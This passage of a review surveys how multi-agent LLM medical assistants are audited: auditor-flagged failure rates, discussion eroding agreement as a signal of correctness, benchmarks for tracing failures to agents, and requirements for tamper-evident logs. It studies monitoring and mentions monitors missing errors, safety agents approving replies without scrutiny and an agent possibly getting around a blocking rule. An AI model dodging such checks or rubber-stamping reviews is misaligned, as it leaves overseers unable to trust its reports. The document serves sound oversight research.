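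For the audit, the researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six datasets, three with text only and three with medical images. They ran every question through all six designs with four models, which makes 14,400 cases. At set points in each discussion, an auditing agent running on Gemini 3 Flash read the log so far and judged whether a particular failure had occurred. It did not interfere with the discussion.

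Before the full audit, clinical experts checked a sample of the auditor's judgements. For each type of failure, they looked at 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not.

| Failure | Cases with a flag | Flags upheld (of 20) | Failures missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reports something that the text or image does not support | 16.63% | 13 | 2 |
| An agent ignores the image or does not answer the question | 4.59% | 17 | 0 |
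| An agent has the wrong specialty for the task | 22.71% | 19 | 0 |
| A specialist shows no specialist knowledge | 42.73% | 12 | 0 |
| An agent repeats earlier views and adds nothing | 98.42% | 17 | 2 |
| An agent ignores a contradiction in the discussion | 9.33% | 14 | 0 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 | 0 |
| The final synthesis or decision relies on who made a claim ("authority bias") | 28.76% | 13 | 0 |
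| The final synthesis or decision ignores conflicts between the agents' reasons | 5.48% | 17 | 1 |
| The coordinator reverses its conclusion without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 | 1 |

*Percentages are shares of the cases in which the auditor checked for that failure. Some designs lack the relevant step.*

The auditor flagged repetition in 98.42 per cent of cases, but it checked each case about three times, and a single flag was enough for the case to count. It flagged 86.89 per cent of the individual checks. Repetition is not always a fault, because agents that already have the right diagnosis may have nothing to add. The rate per check was highest on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions that the systems usually answered correctly. The result shows that later rounds of agreement rarely added evidence, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong.

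The 5.11 per cent figure understates how readily a majority overrides a correct minority, because most cases had no correct minority to override. When a disagreement lasted into the second or third round, the auditor flagged an overridden minority in 17 to 19 per cent of the coordinator's reports.

Some rates also depended heavily on the model. On text questions, the auditor found authority bias in 3.09 per cent of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34.04 per cent with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On images, even GPT-5.2 had a rate of 22.64 per cent.

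### Three specialists and one mistake

One exam question asks which enzyme a baby lacks. The baby was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting on baby food. MedAgents, running on Qwen3-8B, consulted agents for paediatrics, genetics and neonatology. All three diagnosed galactosaemia, in which the body can't process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk, and reasoned that baby food had introduced lactose into the diet.

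But milk contains lactose, and this baby had tolerated feeding from birth. An illness that begins with weaning better fits hereditary fructose intolerance, which was the correct answer. The coordinator did not check the timing. It wrote that "all three specialists" agreed and that "Neonatology further supports this". It treated the neonatology agent's answer as separate evidence, although that agent was the same model repeating the same false premise under another title.

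A majority can mislead a coordinator too. When MedAgents considered a question about enlarged ventricles, the radiology agent correctly identified the enlargement, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called the ventricles normal. The coordinator acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but chose "normal" because two of the three agents had. In another case, three agents used incompatible staging rules but reached the same wrong answer about lymph nodes in oesophageal cancer, and the coordinator attributed the conflict to terminology.

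### How far to trust the rates

The experts upheld 152 of the auditor's 200 flags, or 76 per cent, and found 6 failures among the 200 steps it had not flagged. The reported rates therefore need a different correction for each type of failure.

Take authority bias. The experts judged single steps, so the right starting point is the share of steps that the auditor flagged, which was 26.97 per cent. They upheld 13 of 20 flags and found no missed failures, which gives

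26.97 × 13/20 + 73.03 × 0/20 ≈ 17.5 per cent

The same correction would reduce the reported 28.76 per cent of cases to about 19 per cent. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because a case with several flags still counts if only one of them is correct.

Because only 20 flags were sampled, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent, which would put authority bias at 11 to 23 per cent of steps. Finding no missed failures also does not prove that there were none. If 5 per cent of the unflagged steps were failures, a sample of 20 would contain none of them more than a third of the time.

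For unsupported observations, the correction goes the other way. The auditor flagged about 10.4 per cent of steps. The experts again upheld 13 of 20 flags, but they also found 2 failures among the 20 unflagged steps:

10.4 × 13/20 + 89.6 × 2/20 ≈ 15.7 per cent

Zhu and colleagues report that the auditor had a sensitivity of 86.7 per cent for unsupported observations, but their sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps, which makes missed failures look rarer than they are. There are so many unflagged steps that even a small share of missed failures outweighs the false alarms. Taking this into account, I estimate that the auditor caught fewer than half of the unsupported observations. My estimate is just as fragile, since it rests on two missed failures.

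The choice of auditor may also have hidden some errors, because the auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, was one of the models being audited. It flagged 3.6 per cent of Gemini's initial image descriptions, 8.3 per cent of GPT-5.2's and 40.2 per cent of those from a small Qwen model. Gemini may be better at reading images, but if the auditor misread a scan in the same way as the agent, it would not flag the mistake.

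The experts often disagreed about authority bias (kappa = 0.48), so its rate depends partly on how a reader distinguishes trusting a colleague's expertise from failing to check the evidence.

In the audit, authority bias rose from 35.30 per cent in the coordinator's first report to 63.23 per cent in the second and 68.75 per cent in the third. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a bias that strengthens from round to round. But the later figures come from far fewer reports (310 and 96, compared with 4,802 in the first round), because most discussions ended after one round. Discussions continued only when the agents could not agree, and coordinators may rely more on job titles in hard cases, whatever the round. A changing mix of models does not explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.2's rate on images also rose, from 37.2 to 82.4 and then 95.2 per cent. To separate the effect of the round from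 the difficulty of the case, the researchers would have to compare first and later reports on the same questions.

### What the log reveals and the summary hides

Even with these corrections, the audit supports part of the case for multi-agent design. The researchers could trace faults to particular steps because the agents' messages were recorded. They could do this even for the five systems that other teams had built; some of the researchers had helped build the sixth, ColaCare. From the final answer alone, they would have known only that the system got the baby's diagnosis wrong. The log shows the false premise about lactose and where the coordinator accepted it. A single model that wrote out the same steps could leave a similar record.

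The audit also shows how the same design can mislead. A clinician who read only the coordinator's report on the baby would learn that three specialists agreed. The transcript does record that agreement, but it is worthless as evidence. Busy readers are most likely to rely on the summary, which can omit a dissenting view or a conflict between reasons. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat unanimous recommendations as hypotheses, and they want interfaces to show the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions.

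That would give a reviewer more information, but finding a fault could still be difficult. The experts who checked the auditor's flags could see the correct answer on the screen, which a clinician reviewing advice to a real patient usually doesn't have.

HealthcareAgent's results matter most for consumer assistants that have a separate agent check drafts, as iCARE does with its ethics agent. The auditor judged that 69.69 per cent of the safety agents' reviews added nothing new. This rate could be lower with real users, because exam questions may give a safety agent little to object to. Still, a logged approval from a safety agent is weak evidence that it examined the reply closely.

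### Agreement before and after discussion

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between agents shows that an answer is right. The researchers adapted the MedAgents design so that three agents each analysed a question alone and voted. A coordinator then summarised the analyses in a few sentences, and the agents read the summary and voted again. They ran this with three open models on 1,272 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions.

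On the US questions, the share of unanimous votes rose from 56–90 per cent, depending on the model, to 84–97 per cent. But the accuracy of the unanimous answers fell by 2 to 9 percentage points.

To measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used a standard score called AUROC:

AUROC = P(A_wrong < A_right) + ½ P(A_wrong = A_right)

Here A_wrong is the level of agreement behind a randomly chosen wrong answer, and A_right is the level behind a randomly chosen right one. A score of 100 per cent means that wrong answers always have less agreement than right ones, and 50 per cent is no better than chance. Across both sets of questions, the score was 62 to 69 per cent for votes before discussion and 54 to 57 per cent for votes afterwards.

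A unanimous final vote can follow either agreement from the start or an initial split, and a log that stores only the final vote does not show which. On the US questions, the final answer was right 81 to 94 per cent of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58 to 63 per cent of the time when they had started with a two-to-one split.

During discussion, a lone dissenter with the right answer switched to the majority's answer in 59 to 72 per cent of cases, and one with a wrong answer did so in 63 to 78 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated a discussion in which about as many agents switched, but only those with wrong answers. The AUROC stayed at 61 to 68 per cent, close to its level before discussion. The damage therefore comes from agents giving up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, not from agreement itself.

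When exactly one of the three agents started with the right answer, the final answer was wrong in 65 to 78 per cent of cases. Zhu and colleagues also found that minorities were overridden, but this result gives a better idea of the risk when a minority exists.

### Attempts at repair

One remedy for false agreement is to use different models, which are less likely to share a mistake. Another is to let the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a short summary. Nguyen and colleagues tried both on the Vietnamese questions. Each table cell shows the figures before and after discussion.

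| Team | Unanimous | Accuracy when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-32B | 72.3% → 94.9% | 79.8% → 72.7% | 14.6% → 25.9% | 65.4% → 53.6% |
| Three different models | 39.6% → 78.9% | 86.3% → 73.5% | 5.4% → 20.9% | 68.1% → 57.4% |
| Three copies, full analyses | 72.5% → 92.7% | 79.2% → 74.3% | 15.1% → 23.8% | 63.3% → 55.3% |

Using different models helped a great deal before the discussion. The team agreed less often and was more likely to be right when it did agree, but discussion removed most of that advantage.

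*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) describes a case in which agents using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed on a wrong diagnosis. The patient had focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease, which the OpenAI agent initially ranked first. By the second round the team had settled on lipodystrophy, a disorder of body fat, and in the third the OpenAI agent went along with it. The final list of diagnoses did not include the right one. Mixed teams also often recover rare diagnoses, according to the same paper, but they need a supervisor that can protect a minority view.

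An easier fix is to keep the votes that agents cast before they read one another's work. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system that refers to a clinician the 20 per cent of questions on which the agents agree least. With Qwen3-32B on the US questions, 16.7 per cent of answers were wrong without referrals. Referring questions based on the final votes reduced the error rate among the remaining questions to 15.5 per cent, while using the first votes reduced it to 10.2 per cent. Whether any agent had changed its vote was nearly as informative as the first votes.

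Developers can also skip the discussion when the first votes agree. This kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure and cut the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0. A reviewer would also have less to read. The researchers also suggest telling agents to keep a minority answer unless they find a specific error in it, but they did not test this.

All of these fixes rely on multiple-choice questions, where a program can count votes. Votes are harder to count when agents write health advice. If one agent writes "see a doctor this week" and another writes "see a doctor if it continues", a developer has to decide whether they agree. Each agent could record how urgently the user needs care, on a fixed scale, before it sees the others' answers. A reviewer could then tell whether a specialist agent had raised a concern and dropped it during the discussion.

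## Finding the agent responsible for a failure

The argument for specialist agents depends on being able to work out which agent caused a failure. Researchers have tested this, mostly on general tasks such as searching the web. They collect logs of failed runs, have experts mark the responsible agent and step, and count how often an automated method picks the same ones.

### What makes an agent responsible

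*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the mistake a reviewer notices first may be the result of an earlier one, so researchers need a rule for choosing which mistake in a log to treat as the cause of the failure.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the point of no return. Suppose that one agent acts at each step of a run. The decisive step is

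t* = min { t : Ω(Rₜ ⊕ C) = 0 for every feasible continuation C }

where Rₜ is the run up to and including step t, ⊕ means "followed by", and Ω is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. In other words, t* is the earliest step after which the run fails whatever happens next. The responsible agent is the one acting at that step, a* = a(t*). *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, similarly looks for the first failure from which the system can't recover.

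When the assistant averaged the wrong week's sleep, the coordinator's request and the data science agent's plan both had the right dates, so the run could still have succeeded after either step. The data science agent then wrote code that selected the wrong nights. Unless a later step compared the code with the request, bad advice would follow. The code is therefore the decisive step, and the data science agent is responsible for the failure.

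Now suppose the developers add a checking agent to compare the dates in the code with those in the request, and it approves the faulty code. The run was still recoverable when the data science agent finished, because the checker could have caught the mistake. Chen and colleagues accept that a verifier is responsible for an error it should have caught but didn't. Adding a safeguard can therefore shift the blame away from the agent that made the mistake.

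A strict reading of the formula could shift the blame even further. Because a language model's replies vary, the coach might have questioned the figure a week later, so failure became inevitable only when the coach sent its reply. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by treating an error as recoverable only if a later component has the explicit job of correcting it, though someone still has to decide which components have that job.

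*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) uses a different test. An error is decisive if correcting that one action, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several errors pass this test, the earliest counts. By this definition, the data science agent is responsible whether or not there is a checker.

A clinical reviewer who asks for the cause may want both answers, because the developers need to fix the code that picks the wrong week and the checker that doesn't work. The reviewer may also care about the memory entry, which hid the mistake from the coach by leaving out the dates, but it would not count as the cause under either definition.

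Both definitions also attribute a failure to one step, even when several steps together caused it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe customer-service agents that each give a customer credit within their own limit but together exceed the company's cap. A health assistant could fail in a similar way if a nutrition agent recommended eating a little less and an exercise agent recommended training a little more, and the user could not safely do both. Developers would probably blame the agent that went first if they used Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the agent that went last if they used Chen and colleagues'. In either case, they would not learn that nothing in the system checks whether the two recommendations are safe together.

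### From partial logs to full traces

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best accuracy of automated methods was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

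The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of the cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with full traces. The traces include each agent's instructions, the exact text it received, its tool calls and a description of the system. The tasks involve answering questions using the web and fixing software.

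In the main test, a model (GPT-4o by default) could list every step's output and open the full input and output of any step before naming the responsible agent and step. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with some of the information missing.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and the correct answer to the task | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace only | 59.1% | 26.1% |
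| Correct answer, but no description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Correct answer, but no agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Correct answer, but only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

Removing the agents' inputs from the log reduced accuracy in identifying the faulty step by more than a third. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether an agent received bad information or misused good information. In the sleep example, if the log omitted the memory entry the coach had read, the coach would seem to have made up its statement that the user gets "about five hours."

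Rerunning part of the system raised accuracy slightly, to 66.7 per cent for identifying the agent and 33.3 per cent for identifying the step. The method proposed up to three suspected errors, replayed the run as far as each one, changed the input so that the agent would avoid the error, and checked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues did not continue these runs to the end because they had found that many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting any single step might not be enough to rescue the task.

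The experts who labelled the traces also disagreed. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then settled every case by discussion, so the benchmark has one answer for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead builds a benchmark around such differences, because annotators can reasonably disagree when they have different ideas of how the system should have done the task. For example, whether someone blames the coach for the sleep advice depends on whether they think it should always check the date of a figure or trust the data science agent.

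### What these rates mean for 50 incidents

Suppose a company uses a tool with this accuracy to investigate 50 harmful answers from a health assistant.

| | Right agent | Wrong agent | Right step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer known | 33 | 17 | 15 | 35 |
| Correct answer unknown | 30 | 20 | 13 | 37 |

The second row is probably closer to real investigations, because a reviewer may know that the advice was harmful without knowing what the ideal reply would have been, whereas the TraceElephant tasks have a known answer or a set of software tests. In 20 of the 50 cases, the tool would identify the wrong agent, and the developers wouldn't know which 20. They might rewrite that agent's instructions and leave the fault in place.

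In about 17 of the other 30 cases, the tool would name the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent-level accuracy is coarser than step-level accuracy because one agent may act many times in a run. Runs of the two multi-agent systems in TraceElephant average 20 to 30 model calls, so the reviewer might still have a lot to read.

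The components that search the web, handle data or edit code caused roughly half of the failures in TraceElephant. Someone who always blamed that kind of component would therefore often be right without reading the logs.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialists. The method found 8 per cent of the decisive steps that fell in the earliest third, 19 per cent of those in the middle third and 52 per cent of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no effect until a later step fails. This is discouraging for health assistants, because the coordinator does much of its work at the start. If it doesn't tell the sleep coach about a user's breathlessness, every later step may look normal.

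### Separate agents or labelled steps

SWE-Agent, one of the three systems in TraceElephant, is a single agent for software work. Chen and colleagues treated its planning, coordination and tool-use functions as separate components, so that a method could attribute a failure to one of them as it would to an agent.

| System | Design | Failures | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
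| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team for each task | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator and fixed specialists | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent | Single agent with labelled functions | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

*Results with the full trace and the correct answer or test results.*

The difference of about 3.4 percentage points for the component amounts to one or two of SWE-Agent's 44 failures. Without the correct answers, SWE-Agent's figure for the step was 27.3 per cent, slightly higher than the other two.

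This comparison is only suggestive. SWE-Agent fixed software while the other two answered questions, and a failed software test may give a reviewer different clues from a wrong answer. The number of components also affects how easy it is to guess the right one. A proper test would run the same tasks through both designs with equally detailed logs. Still, the result fits Xu and colleagues' proof that one model working through labelled steps can leave the same transcript as several agents.

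### Newer methods

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so its results may understate what a tool could do now. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Who&When failures. Its method lists every suspicious step, maps how the steps depend on one another and chooses a likely source of the failure. A model then estimates, without rerunning the system, how correcting nearby steps would have changed the outcome.

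When given the correct answer, DCFA found the right step in 44.79 per cent of the failures from automatically generated teams, averaged over six models, and in 20.69 per cent of those from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One. The best results for any model were 53.17 and 24.14 per cent. The hand-built systems' runs averaged 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the automatically generated teams.

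Even a newer model, GPT-5, was right only 15.87 per cent of the time for the generated teams and 3.45 per cent for the hand-built systems when it simply read the whole log and named a step as the cause of the failure.

In one failure analyzed with DCFA, a web agent returned an incomplete description of a programming language, the orchestrator passed it on without checking it, and another agent made up a solution from it. DCFA estimated that correcting either of the first two steps would have helped, but not enough for the run to succeed. It attributed the failure to the agent that made up the solution because, by its estimate, correcting that step would have helped most. A developer trying to prevent similar failures might still start with the web agent.

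*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports better results without access to the correct answer. The method separates the source of a piece of information from how the next agent used it. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reaches the final answer. A log that links the answer to the program would give a reviewer the right source, but the fault lies in how the agent read the program's output.

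BLADE uses Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each. Jev judges which earlier steps each step relied on. For up to two of these sources, it classifies the step as using the source faithfully, introducing an error, passing one on or repairing one. Finally, Jev uses the whole log and these judgements to pick the decisive step, which can be one it had not flagged. In the sleep example, such an audit should mark the code as introducing an error, because it departs from the dates in the plan, and the coach's reply as passing one on.

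| Failures | Right agent | Right step | Right step when Jev only reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Natural, generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Planted, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Planted, DyLAN (agents debate) | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Planted, MetaGPT (agents work in sequence) | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |

BLADE found the right step in only 31.0 per cent of the hand-built system's natural failures, compared with 80.9 per cent of failures in which researchers had planted the error, although both sets come from Magentic-One. Run length may explain part of this gap, since accuracy on the planted failures fell from 78.8 per cent for runs of four to seven agent steps to 56.1 per cent for longer ones. An error planted in an otherwise sound run may also be easier to spot than one that develops from a poor plan. The natural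 failures are the better guide to how the tool would perform in real incidents.

BLADE's individual flags were also much less reliable for natural failures. When it flagged an agent's decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive step 59.5 per cent of the time in the planted Magentic-One failures but only 11.9 per cent in the natural Who&When failures. A reviewer who followed one of these flags in a natural failure would usually look at the wrong step.

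Guo and colleagues also measured how much each kind of evidence contributed. Adding only the links between steps changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points on four sets of failures. Adding judgements about how agents used their sources raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. The inconsistent benefit of the links alone is relevant to the claim that tracing outputs back to agents makes a system easier to understand.

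Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 failures cost about $1.90, so expense is unlikely to be an obstacle. Accuracy is the problem, and Wang and colleagues advise using DCFA to assist human analysis in high-stakes settings, not to replace it.

### A medical benchmark

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested failure attribution in a medical setting, using only synthetic patients. Its RehabTeam system plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. One agent assesses the patient, another chooses a treatment plan and a physiotherapist agent monitors it.

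The researchers planted plausible faults. In one, the agent that chooses the plan picks the right one but sets the intensity too high. In another, the robot reports a sensory problem that doesn't fit the child's ability to walk. In a third, a parent presses the team to schedule too many sessions. The benchmark has 15 scenarios, each with one, two or five such faults, and a method has to identify exactly which of seven possible sources caused them. The sources include the agents, the robot, the patient, the parent and the communication channels.

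This wider list of possible causes suits health assistants better than a list of agents alone. A wrong sleep average might come from a loose watch or a user who forgot to wear it, and a reviewer who had to choose an agent would blame the wrong thing.

In the POIROT method, each agent responds to a failure by reviewing its own behaviour and what it saw of the others, then voting privately on what went wrong. Across three models and three benchmarks, only one of them medical, these votes identified the source of the failure more often than a single outside model that read the whole log. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine comparisons and as large as 50 percentage points.

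The comparison may favor the agents in the scenarios with several faults. When the method combines the votes, it selects as many suspects as there were faults, a number that an investigator would not know. The outside model had to name the full combination itself, and the paper does not describe giving it that number.

Letting the agents share their assessments before they voted made the results worse. They tended to settle on the same suspect, often the wrong one, and questioning one another did not fix the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in medical consultations, where discussion made agreement a less reliable sign of a correct answer. A company that asks its agents to explain an incident should therefore collect their accounts separately.

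### Findings that a reviewer can check

An attribution tool that is often wrong can still be useful if a person can quickly check its findings. Ma and colleagues tested this with simulated office workflows. For each fault it found, their auditing agent had to fill in a structured report covering where the agents' interaction failed, how the failure developed, which rule it broke, which log steps support the finding, and what should change.

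In one case, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager was inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out this qualification, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the company had approved the discount. The structured report linked these steps, so a reviewer could open each one and see where the meaning changed.

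Ma and colleagues gave the auditing agent 100 logs, 44 of which contained a planted failure. With the structured report, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that existed in the log. When the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a simple request for a free-text audit, only 42 of its 87 findings cited real steps. It detected 44 of the planted failures with the structured report and 43 in free text, so the main benefit of the format was that people could check the findings.

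Models using the format still differed in how well they audited. DeepSeek V4 Pro also found all 44 planted failures, and 83 of its 85 findings had usable citations. Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the failures, and 21 of its 28 findings had usable citations.

The program checked only that each cited step existed, so a valid citation doesn't prove that the finding is right. Ma and colleagues used a separate assessment to judge whether the step supported the conclusion. The auditing agent also reported faults in 33 of the 56 logs without a planted failure. These weren't necessarily false alarms, since the workflows could also fail in unplanned ways. In a later set of 100 runs, the researchers reviewed 30 unplanned findings and classed 28 as related risks or operational failures and 2 as unproven leads. A hospital or company would still need somebody with time to sort through such reports.

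The EAIR experiments also tested whether the diagnoses led to working repairs. One agent changed the workflow in response to a finding, another reviewed the change, and the researchers then reran the workflow. Across five kinds of failure, the targeted failure recurred in 3 of 100 new runs. In one workflow, a specialist agent with access to personnel and other restricted records had disclosed protected information in 70 of 90 runs with various models. After the repair, the system passed on the requester's permissions with each request, and the failure did not recur in 20 new runs with one model.

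The researchers found a fault, changed something and saw the fault go away, which is better evidence of practical value than an accuracy score. But the workflows were small and simulated, and the repairing agent could edit them freely. The permissions repair also changed the handoff between agents, so a developer who had only asked which agent was to blame might have missed it.

### What the record must contain

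All these methods depend on the log. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues name five dimensions of auditability, one for each part of the verdict V, and propose ways to measure them.

| Dimension | Main measures | What the sleep example requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the required fields that survive for each action | The code and its result, not just a note that the agent ran some code |
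| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases recorded; amount missing | Retries, checks and approvals as well as the final version |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the log can settle; delay before somebody detects a violation | The dates requested and the dates used, in separate fields |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | Links from the coach's reply through the memory entry to the data science agent's run |
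| Evidence integrity | Level of protection against tampering; time needed to verify the record | Proof that nobody changed the dates after the complaint |

A log can record a high share of actions but have low fidelity, meaning that its entries omit required information. Suppose the developers require each memory entry to record the claim, its author, the dates it covers and the calculation behind it. The entry "User sleeps 5.2 hours a night" counts fully towards the share of actions recorded, but its fidelity is 25 per cent because it contains only the claim, one of the four required fields.

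Logging an agent's whole lifecycle matters because the same final action can have different histories. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends an email after a rule blocks its first attempt and a person approves the second. If the log records only the sent email, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the rule. Similarly, if the log shows no safety check, the check may not have happened or the software may not have recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each phase could resolve this ambiguity.

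Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry in the record without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a mathematical code ties each entry to the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the company that produced it.

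Protecting a log against later changes does not correct entries that were wrong when the system wrote them. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) shows that a clinical multi-agent pipeline can log the wrong agent's name unless it verifies each agent's identity.

Keeping good records need not slow an assistant down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The record identifies the agent that made the call, but only part of the chain of agents that led to it. Recording the full chain remains an open problem, which arises because agents in a multi-agent assistant delegate to one another.

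Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when its measurements reach thresholds chosen for its use, but they give no guidance on where to set them, so a developer could choose lenient thresholds and call an assistant auditable. Nian and colleagues also have not yet completed an audit of a working system on all five dimensions, and their evidence comes from tools they built themselves.

Detailed records also put users' privacy at risk. TraceElephant's results support keeping every agent's full input, but in a health assistant those inputs contain the user's symptoms, medication and test results, and several agents may receive copies of the same data. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting sensitive details and limiting who can see the log. They have not shown which measures would still leave enough evidence for an audit.

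## Comparisons with single-agent assistants

Most studies that compare multi-agent assistants with single-agent ones measure accuracy, and some also measure cost. Very few measure whether a person can understand and check the answers, and Heydari and colleagues' comparison did not. Many of the researchers still claim better transparency as well as better results.

### Eighty tasks at once

In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026), Klang, Omar and colleagues gave four language models batches of 5 to 80 tasks. Each task was to find research abstracts, extract details from a discharge note or calculate a drug dose. In the single-agent design, one model received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the multi-agent design, a coordinator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool, then collected the answers. A program counted an answer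 as right only if it matched the correct text exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

As the number of tasks rose from 5 to 80, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 65.3 per cent for the multi-agent design and from 73.1 to 16.6 per cent for the single agent. The effect of workload was clearest for GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the four models. As a single agent, it scored 96 per cent with 5 tasks, equal to its highest multi-agent score, but only 33.9 per cent with 80. Its multi-agent accuracy stayed between 91.4 and 96 per cent throughout.

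Time and token use also depended on the workload. For GPT-4.1 mini, the multi-agent design took about three times as long as the single agent with 5 tasks but a little over a third as long with 80. With 80 tasks, it used 60,000 tokens, compared with the single agent's 3.9 million.

Klang and colleagues attribute the gap to what is in the context of each model call. A worker's context contains only its own task, while the single agent's contains 80 unrelated tasks. This explanation is plausible, but a developer could get the same benefit from a single agent by giving it one task at a time and clearing its context in between. The study did not test that arrangement. A consumer health assistant also usually gets one question at a time, so the results for small batches are more relevant to it.

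The paper adds that the multi-agent design creates "a transparent audit trail" because developers can log and replay every call. In Mount Sinai's press release about the study, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, co-author Mahmud Omar makes the stronger claim that "when a single agent handles everything, you can't trace where it went wrong." But the researchers didn't ask anyone to trace an error in either design, and developers can log a single agent's tool calls too. A log that mixes 80 tasks would probably be harder to read than 80 short logs. The token counts exaggerate this difference, though, because a model processes the growing conversation again at every call, and the repeated tokens are counted each time.

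Independent tasks are also the easiest to trace. If one patient's dose is wrong, only one worker and one tool were involved in calculating it, and no other worker's output affected it. The coordinator only chose the tool and copied the result into a list, so a reviewer has one short record to read and perhaps one routing decision to check. Sleep advice is harder to trace because its parts depend on one another. A bad answer could come from a fault in the calculation, the coordinator's request, the memory or the merging, and there is no exact correct text to compare it with.

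### Whether dividing the work improves accuracy

Wu and colleagues made a more informative comparison because they varied the prompts as well as the number of agents. Their multi-agent headache system has one agent for each of seven warning signs. Some prompts asked only a short question, such as whether the patient had a thunderclap headache (one that becomes severe very suddenly). Others added a definition, a list of signs and a decision rule from clinical guidelines. They tested both kinds of prompt with a single agent and with several, using five open models and 90 published cases that two headache specialists had labelled.

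They scored each combination by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the system's warning signs that were correct and R (recall) is the share of the true warning signs that it found. They calculated F1 for each case and averaged the results.

| Model | One agent, short questions | One agent, guidelines | Several agents, short questions | Several agents, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
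| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Dividing the work among agents lowered the score for four of the five models when they were given short questions, by up to 0.181. When they were given guidelines, dividing the work raised the score for all five, by 0.011 to 0.110. The guidelines made the single agent slightly worse with every model, perhaps because it had to apply seven sets of criteria at once.

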